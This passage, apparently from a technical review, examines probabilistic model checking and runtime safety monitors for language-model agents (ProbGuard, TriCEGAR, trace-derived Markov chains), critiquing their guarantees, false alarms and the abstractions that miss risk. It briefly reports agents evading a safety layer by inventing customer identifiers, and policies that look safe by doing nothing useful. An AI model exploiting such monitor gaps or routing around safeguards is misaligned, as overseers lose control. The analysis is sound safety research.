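If the prompt also contained earlier moves, the program would need a separate query for every history. One of the tasks has only 17 states, but each move can have up to three outcomes, so ten moves could produce $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ histories. Codex and similar agents put earlier steps in the prompt, so the method doesn't apply to them directly.

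Gross and colleagues tested five small open models. In Taxi, the agent must not run out of fuel. Frozen Lake is a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the stock market task, the agent must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

| Policy | Taxi | Frozen Lake | Stock market |
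|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | timed out |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement-learning baseline | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's zero on Frozen Lake, apparently the best result in that column, comes from a policy that can reach only four cells. The goal is six moves from the start, so the agent never gets there. The chain's four states and ten transitions fit a policy that always walks into the top wall, slipping left and right along the top row. An agent can do well on a safety query without doing anything useful, so an analyst should also compute the probability of reaching the goal. The same applies to the stock market, where an agent can avoid bankruptcy by never buying.

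The results hold for one prompt format and one seed. Changing the seed gives a different policy, with a different chain. Checking a randomised policy exactly would require the probability of each action in each state, but the software that Gross and colleagues used to run the models does not supply the token probabilities needed to compute the action probabilities.

Speed is the other limit, and nearly all the time goes into querying the language model. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, took over four hours on Frozen Lake, or about 15 minutes per state. Even at one second per query, querying the model for a million reachable states would take more than 11 days.

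### A tree of likely tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* keeps the language model's memory but limits the length of the text. Each state of the chain is the whole text so far from a given prompt, so the chain is a tree. At each step the program keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has kept $k$ of them. It sends the probability of the other tokens to an end state and doesn't explore them. A scoring function labels each text, for example by counting male and female terms or by measuring its similarity to a known book.

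| Prompt and event | Model | $\alpha$, $k$, tokens | States | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": more male terms than female | Gemma-2B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 16,913 | 0.0020 |
| Same | Llama-2-7b | 0.8, 15, 5 | 188,108 | 0.0003 |
| Same | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| Opening of *Lolita*: over 90 on the similarity score | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
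| Same | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "The exam was": positive sentiment | Llama-2-7b | 0.9, 5, 4 | 690 | 0.01 |
| "The exam was": negative sentiment | Llama-2-7b | 0.9, 5, 4 | 768 | 0.003 |

These probabilities are exact for the truncated tree, but the tree can leave out most of what the language model might write. If the limit $k$ never takes effect, each step keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of the probability, so $L$ steps keep at least $\alpha^L$. This is 33% for $\alpha = 0.8$ and five tokens, but only 0.6% for a readability test with $\alpha = 0.6$ and ten tokens. When $k$ does take effect, the tree can keep even less. The paper doesn't report how much probability the tree keeps in any of its experiments.

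Because the program keeps the language model's original probabilities instead of rescaling them, the computed probability of an event is a lower bound for the full language model, provided the end state doesn't count as an instance of the event. The upper bound is that number plus the probability of reaching the end state, which the model checker could compute with one more query.

For the *Lolita* prompt, the lower bound shows that Gemma-7B continues with text very close to the original at least a third of the time. But if $k$ never takes effect, the true values could be as high as 0.47 for Gemma-2B and 0.74 for Gemma-7B, so the figures don't prove that the larger model copies more. A truncated tree can prove that a language model does something forbidden fairly often, but it can prove that the model rarely does so only if the missing probability is also small.

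For Gemma-2B generating two tokens, raising the limit on tokens kept per step from nine to 32,000 increased the tree from 499 to 9,637 states and the probability of more male terms from 0.004 to 0.005. Both trees used $\alpha = 0.9$, so even the larger one could leave out up to 19% of the probability.

Some of the paper's written conclusions are not supported by its numbers. It describes Llama's continuations of "The exam was" as predominantly negative, although its figures give positive sentiment a higher probability (0.01) than negative sentiment (0.003). Running time also seriously limits the method. For Mistral, building and checking the tree took about 13 hours for five tokens, far fewer than a typical answer contains.

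### When the environment has no exact model

Robots rarely operate in an environment with known transition probabilities. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang estimate them for a wheeled robot with a learned controller by counting moves between five states in 300 sampled runs. One state represents negligible risk, three represent increasing closeness to an obstacle and one represents a crash. The paper combines this five-state chain with a two-state chain that records whether the mission is still in progress, then uses PRISM to compute properties such as the probability of finishing without a crash.

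This chain resembles the product construction but omits the environment's true state and the controller's state. A robot driving towards a wall is in the same state as one driving away from it at the same distance, although the first is much more likely to crash. The mission chain also has the same chance of finishing at every step, so missions can end before the robot could have reached its goal.

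Dong and colleagues found that their results changed little after about 300 runs, and they computed no confidence intervals. This stability doesn't show whether the states were well chosen.

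## Model checking of agent workflows learned from traces

The wheeled robot's five-state chain was a tool for analysis before deployment. ProbGuard uses the same kind of chain while an agent is running, to warn or stop it before it breaks a safety rule. Wang and colleagues first posted it in August 2025 under the name Pro2Guard, and are due to present it at a software engineering conference in October 2026. It combines predicate abstraction, smoothed counts and PRISM queries, as the stove example shows.

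### From a safety rule to an alarm

The rule forbids a household agent from leaving the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard takes its three predicates from the rule: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, and the agent has been away for at least ten minutes. Each can be true or false, which gives eight combinations. The analyst removes the impossible ones, such as the agent being in the kitchen but having been away for at least ten minutes.

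The analyst also lists the possible moves between states. For example, a car that has crashed can't then reach its destination. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of each possible move and none of the impossible ones. If four moves are possible from "stove off, agent in kitchen", the estimated probability of turning the stove on rises from 31/184, or 16.85%, to 32/188, or 17.02%.

Suppose the counts give the following probabilities, leaving out steps in which the state stays the same. (These numbers are made up, because only the 31/184 comes from the paper's text.)

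| State | Next state | Probability of staying safe |
|---|---|---|
| *off*: stove off, agent in kitchen | *on* (0.6) or *done* (0.4) | 0.91 |
| *on*: stove on, agent in kitchen | *off* (0.6) or *away* (0.4) | 0.86 |
| *away*: stove on, agent out for under ten minutes | *on* (0.9) or *unsafe* (0.1) | 0.77 |

The last column gives the probability PRISM computes for the query `P=? [ G !"unsafe" ]`, where G means "always". The chain needs the state *done* for finished tasks. Without it, every probability would be zero, because an agent that cooks forever will eventually stay away too long.

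ProbGuard raises an alarm when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 0.9$, it raises the alarm as soon as the agent turns the stove on, so it would flag even ordinary cooking. With $\theta = 0.8$, it does so when the agent leaves the kitchen with the stove on, and with $\theta = 0.7$ there is no alarm before the violation. When a monitor has only a few abstract states, changing the threshold can produce only a few different behaviours.

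Because the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can compute the probabilities in advance and look them up. This cuts the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to under 50 for chains of up to 32 states. After an alarm, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to the prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current abstract state and the predicted risk of the dangerous move. An agent that receives a warning still chooses its next action.

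Predicates taken from the rule are enough to recognise a violation but may omit information needed to predict one. For example, an agent fetching a parcel from the porch will probably be back sooner than one carrying in the groceries, but the chain assigns both the same risk because both are in the state *away*.

### Rules with a time limit

The state *away* also covers both one-minute and nine-minute absences, so the predicted risk stays at 0.23 until the violation. For driving rules, Wang and colleagues solve this problem with a countdown automaton. Such a rule has the form "whenever $A$ happens, $B$ must follow within $K$ steps". The automaton starts in *idle*. When $A$ happens without $B$, it moves to *wait($K$)*, and each further step without $B$ lowers the count by one. If $B$ happens, the automaton returns to *idle*. If time runs out, it moves to *violation* and stays there.

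ProbGuard runs the automaton alongside the learned chain, so each state of the combined model pairs an abstract state with a count. Checking the time limit then only requires computing the probability of reaching *violation*. The automaton has $K+3$ states, so a limit of $K = 200$ steps can make the model about 200 times larger.

In the stove example, each step takes one minute and the agent has a 30% chance of returning at each step. The risk is $0.7^{10}$, or 3%, when the agent has ten chances left to return, and 34% when it has three. A monitor with $\theta = 0.7$ would therefore ignore a short absence and raise an alarm during a long one.

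The printed definition has a small error. If $B$ first happens one step after the deadline, the automaton returns to *idle* instead of recording a violation. This extends a ten-second limit by only a tenth of a second, but it extends a two-step limit by half, and one of the driving rules has a two-step limit.

The countdown also doesn't change the learned probabilities. In the chain, the agent still has a 30% chance of returning at every step, even if the recorded runs show that agents who have been away for eight minutes have usually forgotten the stove. To capture the effect of time away, ProbGuard would have to include the count in the state when it estimates the probabilities, which would leave much less data for each state.

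### Fewer unsafe runs and fewer finished tasks

The household experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, as the agent in simulated tasks from the SafeAgentBench benchmark. ProbGuard learned a chain for each task from 30 runs of that task. The first two columns of figures below come from Wang and colleagues, and the last two compare those figures with the unmonitored agent's.

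| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs prevented | Completions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% | | |
| Halt, 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halt, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halt, 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halt, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompt, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

The strictest halting monitor prevents nearly all unsafe runs because it halts nearly every run. At least 87% of runs end with the task unfinished and no unsafe action taken.

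ProbGuard does only slightly better than halting runs at random, which would remove the same share of unsafe runs as of completions. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, which suggests that every run either became unsafe or completed its task. If so, the four halting rows imply an AUROC of about 0.63. The chain's predictions therefore contain some information about which runs will become unsafe, but too little to justify halting an agent whose work matters.

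Re-prompting works much better, preventing two thirds of the unsafe runs and losing a fifth of the completions. The alarm is the same as in the 0.9 halting row, so the improvement comes from what happens after it. An agent that gets an unnecessary warning can still finish its task. It's unclear how much the chain contributes, because a fixed reminder of the safety rule at every step might work about as well, and the paper doesn't test that. It does compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier tool that checks hand-written rules at each step, but reports only that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens, not how often AgentSpec's runs were unsafe.

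Smoothing may explain some of the lost completions. If a state has three valid moves and the agent left it five times in the recorded runs, but never to *unsafe*, the imaginary observation alone gives *unsafe* a probability of 12.5%. At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would halt every run that enters this state.

The results are hard to extend to other settings for two reasons. The agent ran at temperature zero, so repeated runs of a task may have been very similar, and the monitor may partly have been matching behaviour it had already recorded. A real household agent also gets new tasks, for which the monitor would not have 30 earlier runs.

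Re-prompting also changes the process that the chain describes. ProbGuard learns the chain from runs without warnings and doesn't update it during deployment. After the first warning, the agent's prompt contains text that appeared in none of those runs, so the predicted risk is still that of an agent that was never warned.

### Early warnings in a driving simulator

The other experiments used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code and contains no language model. ProbGuard needs only a record of states, so it can monitor either kind of system. Wang and colleagues measured how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard raised an alarm, and compared the result with that of REDriver, a tool that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. The REDriver column gives results for the strictest of its three settings.

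| Scenario | Rule | $\theta=0.3$ | $\theta=0.5$ | $\theta=0.7$ | REDriver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop for yellow | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| 2 | Stop for red | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 3.30 |
| 3 | No collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 | 0.77 |
| 4 | Stop for red | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 | 3.53 |
| 5 | Stop for red | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 | 8.04 |
| 6 | No collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 | 1.71 |
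| 7 | Stop in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| False alarms on safe runs | | 0% | 75% | 100% | not reported |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. A device that sounded at the start of every trip would have the same detection and false-alarm rates and give even longer warnings. Only the column for $\theta = 0.3$ is usable, because it has no false alarms. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning in that column is shorter than a second, which is too late for most interventions.

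At that threshold, REDriver warns earlier in three scenarios, ProbGuard in two, and they tie in the other two. The paper doesn't give REDriver's false-alarm rate, so we can't tell which tool is better. It also doesn't give the number of safe runs behind its percentages, so ProbGuard's true false-alarm rate at $\theta = 0.3$ could be well above zero.

The yellow-light warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation, which is odd because the car has only ten seconds to stop. The countdown could not have started until almost six seconds after the warning. All three thresholds give the same time, and so does REDriver, which uses a completely different calculation. Both tools may have raised the alarm at the very start of the run. This could happen if the chain came from a scenario in which most recorded runs broke the law, since the predicted risk would be high from the first step. The alarm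 would then reflect the risk of the scenario as a whole rather than a dangerous moment in the run. The safe runs don't rule this out, because they came from different traffic situations, such as pedestrian crossings and lane changes.

In scenario 3, the chain gives a slow car a collision risk of 47% when no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead, and 57% when a vehicle with priority is ahead. These values explain the jump from 1.76 to 23.87 seconds, because the first state triggers an alarm only at the strictest threshold. Wang and colleagues call the predictions well calibrated, but they don't compare the predicted risks with how often cars in these states crashed. Given the false alarms at 0.5 and 0.7, that comparison seems necessary before anyone treats 47% as a real probability.

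### Thirty runs and the guarantee

ProbGuard's algorithm is supposed to record runs until a PAC bound holds, but the experiments stopped at 30 runs per scenario, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is too few. They calculate the following requirements for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Domain | Guarantee | Conditioning $B$ | Runs required | Runs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | every starting state | 1 to 481 | 530 to 100,000 | 30 |
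| Driving | overall failure rate only | not needed | 185 to 1,016 | 30 |

The stronger guarantee is unattainable for driving because $B$ is between 10 million and 100 million. Apollo reports its state ten times a second, so the car remains in the same abstract state at more than 99.9% of steps. Recording only changes of state would remove most of this problem, but the countdown automaton could no longer measure time.

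By the Chernoff bound, thirty runs are enough to estimate a single failure rate to within 0.25 with 95% confidence. A state in the middle of a run may have far less data. If only five runs passed through it and all ended safely, its true risk could still be as high as 45%. The difference between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 means little when the uncertainty is this large.

The less demanding guarantee for driving covers only the failure rate from the start of a run, while the monitor computes the risk from the run's current state. Wang and colleagues describe it as a guarantee for the property ProbGuard checks at runtime, but that is correct only for the first check of each run.

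An analyst could get a guarantee for later states without using the chain, by counting how many of the recorded runs that ever entered *away* ended badly. This requires no Markov assumption, and 185 such runs are enough to estimate the proportion with an error of 0.1. The result is an average risk after entering *away*, so it may still hide differences between runs. It also provides a simple test of the chain. If the chain predicts a risk of 0.23 on entering *away*, but 40% of those runs ended badly, and there were enough of them to rule out chance, the abstract states omit information that affects the risk.

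The paper reports no such test. It lists the Markov assumption as a threat to validity and states that the PAC guarantees "do not cover misspecification caused by an inadequate abstraction".

### Learning the abstraction as well

ProbGuard requires an expert to choose the unsafe condition and write the abstraction, which took about 200 lines of code for the household agent. AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025) also relies on hand-written states but learns its model during deployment. It monitors an agent's inputs and outputs, translates them into events, and updates an MDP as new events arrive. A model checker then recomputes the probabilities of success and failure. Unlike a fixed chain, the model can follow changes in the agent. But the translation rules can stop working when a tool's interface changes, so somebody has to maintain them.

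*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that work by learning the abstract states from the logs. At each tool call, the program records the tool and a set of variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests passed. A developer still has to choose these variables. The program then builds a decision tree that splits on conditions such as "more than zero files written", and each leaf is an abstract state.

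To choose a question, the program looks at which tool the agent called next. Write $B$ for a group of recorded moments, and $H(B)$ for the entropy of the next tool in that group. A question that splits $B$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$ has the information gain

$$H(B) - \frac{|B_1|}{|B|}H(B_1) - \frac{|B_2|}{|B|}H(B_2).$$

Suppose the agent ran the tests next in half of 100 recorded moments and committed its code in the other half. The entropy of the next tool is 1 bit. If the question "have the tests passed?" splits the moments into two groups of 50, and 90% of the moments in each group have the same next tool, the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits and the gain is 0.53 bits. The program chooses the question with the highest gain, repeats this within each group, and stops when no gain is large enough.

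The states and tools then form an MDP. The program estimates its probabilities by counting, without smoothing, and sends the MDP to the model checker Storm, which computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools.

### Splitting on the wrong signal

The next tool seems a poor basis for these states. An MDP leaves the choice of action open, so two situations can be merged even if the agent would choose different tools in them, provided that each tool has the same probabilities of leading to each abstract state from both. The tree does not take this condition into account. Suppose an agent always runs the tests after editing a file, and the tests fail only when the disk is full. The next tool is the same whether or not the disk is full, so the tree gains nothing by splitting on disk space, and the MDP averages the two cases.

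Each variable can also appear only once on a path through the tree. If the program records the number of failed commands, the tree can separate one failure from several, but it can't split on that number again to separate two from five. That may not be enough for the coding agent whose fifth error is much more dangerous than its first.

The design includes a repair step, which gives the tool its name (CEGAR stands for counterexample-guided abstraction refinement). If the model violates a property, the model checker returns a path that leads to the violation, and the tool looks for that path in the recorded runs. If no run contains it, the tool treats it as spurious and splits the state where the path leaves the recorded behaviour. Ordinary CEGAR checks each path against the actual rules of the system being checked, as in the work on neural policies by Vinzent and colleagues. Logs are weaker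 evidence because they may lack a dangerous path that is merely rare, in which case the repair could remove a real danger from the model.

In the access example, only runs with write access reach *unsafe*, but the merged chain also contains a path to it from read-only access. The repair step would correctly identify this path as an error, because no run ever took it. It would then look for a split that better predicts the next tool. If both kinds of run use the same tool next, separating them does not improve the prediction, so the procedure stops with the error still in the model.

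All of this applies only to the design, because Koohestani and colleagues have not built the repair step, which is "deferred to future research". Their prototype learns the initial tree, builds the MDP and runs the queries. They report no test of whether the resulting states are Markov. A natural first test would compare first-order and second-order models, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does for its clusters.

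### What the queries and the evaluation measure

The minimum probability of failure is an odd quantity for a safety monitor to track, because it can understate the agent's risk. For the coding agent's MDP from the first section, the monitor would report 0.033, the probability of failure if the agent always gives up after an error, even if the agent always retries and its probability of failure is 0.113. A high minimum justifies a warning, since failure is then likely whatever the agent does, but a low minimum only shows that some safe way of acting exists in the model. A cautious monitor would use the maximum instead.

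Koohestani and colleagues evaluated a different function, which detects unusual runs. The prototype multiplies the probabilities of all the moves in a run and flags the run if the logarithm of the product is far below the average. They generated 1,000 ordinary runs of random file reads and writes, and another 1,000 with deliberate anomalies, such as extreme lengths or far more reads than writes. The prototype detected anomalies in length and read–write balance, but also raised many false alarms about the balance. The paper doesn't report detection or false-alarm rates.

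This method can detect very long runs with almost no model, because length alone makes a run look unlikely. If each move has a probability of 0.5, the log-likelihood is −14 after 20 moves and −139 after 200. A very short run has a high likelihood, so the rule as written would miss it unless it contained a move the model had never seen. For use during a run, the paper proposes comparing runs at fixed points, for example after 10, 20 and 30 moves, which removes the effect of length.

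These random file operations also don't show how well the method models a language-model agent. The evaluation doesn't compare predicted probabilities of success or failure with observed rates, so it doesn't test the main purpose of the MDP.

### The place of probabilistic monitors among other safety checks

Probabilistic models are rare in this field. Dantas and colleagues divide 38 studies into specification, verification and enforcement, and classify only ProbGuard as probabilistic. Thirteen of the others use temporal logic, mostly to check fixed rules. AgentGuard was not among the 38, but a repeated search in September 2026 found it, and all three reviewers judged it eligible. They added it to the discussion but left the original list unchanged.

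Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low", the lowest of their four grades, because it comes from one study in two narrow domains. Seven of their nine main claims get the same grade. They also report the household completion rate under re-prompting as 80.4%, but the actual rate was 47.74%. The 80.4% is the share of the original completions that remained under re-prompting.

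In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, a safety layer blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents kept trying other routes, such as inventing customer identifiers. Dantas and colleagues call this problem the verifier tax, and suggest that probabilistic monitors avoid it because they issue warnings and leave the agent free to find a safe plan.

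ProbGuard's results support this only in part. Its strictest halting mode prevented 94% of unsafe runs, but only a tenth of tasks were completed, much like the verifier tax. Re-prompting does far better, but it doesn't turn unsafe runs into safe successes. Assuming no completed run was also unsafe, the share of tasks completed safely fell from 59% without the monitor to 48% with it. Most of the prevented unsafe runs therefore seem to have become unfinished tasks. That may be acceptable when the monitor prevents a hazard such as a lit stove, but not when it prevents a harmless spreadsheet error.

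## What recorded agent runs show about memory and prediction

The papers on ProbGuard and TriCEGAR don't test whether their abstract states have the Markov property. Most of the evidence on this question comes from work with other aims, such as estimating reliability, debugging agents and predicting failure.

### A test that can reject the chain

TraceToChain, the tool presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, rejects a chain if it fails either of two tests. The first compares predicted and recorded times to success and uses only successful runs. The second compares the chain with a second-order chain using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The second-order chain has the better AIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the number of extra parameters.

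A simulation shows that the time test isn't enough. In 15 sets of artificial runs, the next state depended partly on the last two states. The time test didn't reject a first-order chain for any of these sets, while AIC rejected it for all 15. Both tests accepted it for all 30 sets that a first-order chain did generate. Success times contain little information about memory because they record when a run ends but not which states it passed through. If the chance of ending in success is the same from every state, and so is the chance of ending in failure, the order in which a run visits states doesn't affect the distribution of success times.

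AIC can also miss memory, because it scores the whole transition table at once. Suppose an agent has five intermediate states, one of which is *error*. The logs contain 160 first errors, 8 of which lead straight to *failure*, and 40 repeated errors, 8 of which also do. The risk is 5% after a first error and 20% after a repeated one. A second-order chain needs about 120 extra parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by more than 120 to get a lower AIC, and the difference between the two kinds of error adds only about 4. If history matters nowhere else in the table, the first-order chain will almost certainly have the lower AIC. A likelihood-ratio test of just these two risks would give clear evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.005).

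For each of seven agent designs, the paper's main experiment generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and predicted the other half. The largest error in the predicted share of runs that succeed within a given number of steps was 0.053. This is within the range expected from chance, since with 200 test runs even the true chain could be off by almost 0.1.

But a simulator, not an agent, generated all of these runs from a Markov chain and added noise to the features of each step. The agent designs are only named after real ones, such as ReAct and Toolformer. The experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one exists, but not whether real agents behave like one. The paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench (coding tasks) and τ-bench (customer service) for later because they first need consistent features for each step.

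### One more step of history

*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a company's technical report on a tool for analysing agent logs, studies real runs. Four language models examined the same 2,737 security warnings about program code and decided whether each was a real vulnerability, producing 10,515 runs of up to 20 steps. The report uses text patterns to sort the steps into 29 behaviours, such as reading the flagged code or recovering from an error.

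In test runs held back from fitting, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 bits to 3.3, equivalent to going from about 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the previous behaviour reduced it by at most another 0.02 bits. Taken at face value, these results suggest that a second-order chain would predict hardly any better than a first-order one, although the first-order chain still leaves most of the uncertainty.

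The 0.02 may understate the real gain. With 29 behaviours there are 841 possible pairs, and the logs contain an average of only about 79 examples of what followed each pair. Estimates from so few examples are noisy, which makes predictions on new runs worse. With plain frequency counts, the loss could easily be 0.1 bits per step, which would hide a real gain of that size. Better estimators lose less, but Dar gives the result in a single sentence and doesn't describe the estimator.

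Even an accurate figure of 0.02 would not rule out dependence on something much earlier. For example, if the type of access determines how a run ends, but several identical *command* steps come in between, the label before the current one adds no information.

Averaging over steps also hides memory that matters only once per run. These runs average 8.3 steps. If one run in 100 ended in *unsafe*, and an event in the first step determined which ones, knowing that event would remove 0.08 bits of uncertainty per run, or 0.01 bits per step. That reduction would be negligible in an order test based on average uncertainty, even though the event predicts every unsafe run.

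Other results in the same report suggest that early information persists. Dar compared how often each behaviour occurred in different runs, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58, one model on two different warnings scored 0.29, and unrelated runs scored 0.23. If each model's chain fully described its runs, two models would behave no more alike on the same warning than on different ones, unless the first label already differed between warnings. A chain fitted to runs on many tasks therefore averages over tasks that produce different behaviour. ProbGuard avoids this in its household experiments by learning a separate chain for each task.

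An agent's opinion also persists. A separate model read the reasoning in 1,200 runs at two points to check whether the agent was leaning towards a verdict. When the agent had stated a position, its final verdict matched that position 90% of the time. The behaviour labels for these earlier steps describe what the agent is doing but don't record which verdict it favours.

### Longer histories in coding logs

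Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found a much larger effect of history. They built a finite machine from the logs of twelve public datasets, which cover coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. They labelled each message, usually with the name of the tool the agent called. They then arranged all runs in a tree, merged every point reached by the same label, and dropped most transitions that occurred only once.

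The resulting machine has one state per label plus a start state, or 7 to 43 states in total. Its state is the last label, so adding transition counts makes it a first-order Markov chain. Cho and colleagues confirm that its predictions are within 0.0009 bits of those from a model based on pairs of neighbouring labels. They also write that two runs with the same labels in a different order end in distinct states, but this is true only if their last labels differ.

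The table gives the uncertainty about the next label, in bits, for four of the datasets.

| Data | No context | Last label | Last seven labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.85 | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 2.46 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Who_and_When (teams of agents) | 2.23 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| ATBench (safety) | 2.80 | 1.24 | 1.18 |

On SWE-agent, using seven labels of context instead of one removes over a third of the uncertainty that remains when only the last label is known. The two columns use different estimators, smoothed counts for one label and logistic regression for seven, so the gap between them doesn't measure memory alone. But a 25-state machine built from 2,000 runs should have little estimation error, so the difference in estimators probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

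This seems to conflict with *Taxi*, perhaps because the two studies define a step differently. Dar treats a tool call and its result as one step, while Cho and colleagues label every message separately. After a reply from the environment, their last label may no longer show which command the agent ran, so a longer context recovers information that a better label would have kept. Cho and colleagues also add six labels of history, where Dar adds one. An analyst should therefore repeat the order test after changing the labels.

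Sequence models improve little on predictions from the last seven labels. An LSTM and a transformer scored within 0.05 bits of the best simple method, which combined the machine's state with those seven labels. The machine is a good compact predictor, but its state adds almost nothing to the recent labels. On SWE-agent, the combination scored 0.686 bits, compared with 0.687 for the seven labels alone.

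The machine helped a language model guess an agent's next action. On customer-service runs, GPT-4.1-mini was right 27.6% of the time when it saw only the run so far, and 65.1% when the prompt also contained the machine's probabilities and common continuations. With a list of typical successful workflows instead, it was right 52.9% of the time. Cho and colleagues used this dataset to choose the prompt format, but the probabilities and continuations also gave higher accuracy than the workflow list on seven other datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points. A description of the whole machine worked no better than the workflow list.

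### Which moves are possible and how likely they are

Cho and colleagues also measure replay fitness, the share of steps in new runs for which the machine has a transition. It is at least 0.997 on every dataset. Replay fitness does not measure memory, because a chain that merges read-only and write-access runs would also replay them all perfectly.

Researchers built a single machine from the customer-service runs of four language models, and it replayed each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that an agent's behaviour depends more on the software around the model than on the model. But the machine contains nearly every transition that any of the four models made, so a score close to 1 was almost guaranteed. A fairer test, which built the machine from one model's runs and replayed another's, gave a fitness of 0.96 to 0.99. This result still supports their conclusion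 as it applies to which transitions occur.

One chain may not serve for all four models, because they differ in how likely each move is, and reachability probabilities depend on those likelihoods. When Cho and colleagues trained a failure predictor on one model's runs and tested it on another's, the average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.79, and the lowest score for any pair was 0.54.

### History in conversations

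In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested memory in chats instead of agent runs. They asked three open language models questions in artificial 20-turn conversations and labelled each reply separately for whether it refused to answer, gave a false answer, or went along with the user's stated doubts or mistakes. Each behaviour gives a two-state chain. If history didn't matter, the chance of a behaviour would be the same whether or not the previous reply showed it.

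The difference was large for refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time after answering. The difference was only 12 or 13 percentage points for false answers to factual questions.

However, Simhi and colleagues had ordered the questions so that neighbours were similar, and a model with no memory would also tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. When they shuffled the questions, the 57-point difference in refusals fell to 9. They interpret this as history losing its influence when the topic keeps changing. They also tested one of the models by keeping the question fixed and varying only the reply before it. The difference was then 17 points on the same dataset and 5 on a second set of harmful requests. This test used only questions to which the model had given both kinds of reply, which are the questions where history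 can have the most effect. History does affect refusals, but the similarity between neighbouring questions probably accounts for most of the original difference.

If the topic causes the persistence, it acts as a hidden variable for anyone fitting a chain to logs, and several earlier replies together indicate it better than the last one alone.

To test for longer memory, Simhi and colleagues measured how much more likely a behaviour was after $k$ replies in a row that showed it than after $k$ replies of which only the oldest did not. The effect fell sharply from $k=1$ to $k=2$ but was still positive at $k=2$ and $k=3$. A first-order chain would show no effect beyond $k=1$, so it captures most of the dependence on past replies but not all of it.

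Labelling errors could explain part of what remains. The program that labelled the replies searched for key phrases and was wrong about 6.5% of the time. When the last label may be wrong, the label before it gives further evidence about what the last reply was, so even a first-order process appears to have a longer memory. With the refusal figures above, this alone would produce an effect of about four percentage points at two replies. The same can happen in any agent logs labelled by a program.

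### Predicting which runs will fail

To predict failure, Cho and colleagues replay each run through the machine and record how often it visits each state, the length of its messages there and the error rate. They add five measures of how surprising the run's transitions are and train a classifier on all these measures. The classifier's AUROC on new runs was 0.94 for telecom customer service, 0.90 for web tasks, 0.89 for both desktop tasks and safety violations, and 0.80 for SWE-agent.

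Much of this information is available without a machine. On SWE-agent, run length alone gives an AUROC of 0.66, and adding simple label counts raises it to 0.72. With the same kind of classifier, a fuller set of sequence features scored 0.793 and the machine's features scored 0.813. Adding the machine's features to neural networks that read the sequence improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of dataset and network. The machine's features are a useful supplement, but the chain does not predict message lengths or error rates, so a high AUROC is weak evidence that its transition probabilities are right.

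Cho and colleagues also prove that the best possible signal for telling failed runs from successful ones is the difference between a run's surprise under a model of successes and its surprise under a model of failures. The proof assumes that the next label depends only on the current state, which their results for coding logs contradict. This may not matter much in practice, since the average AUROC fell by 0.02 when they based the surprise measures on the last two labels instead of one.

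On SWE-agent, the features reach 92% of their final AUROC halfway through a run. A live monitor can't use that figure directly, because the halfway point is known only after the run ends.

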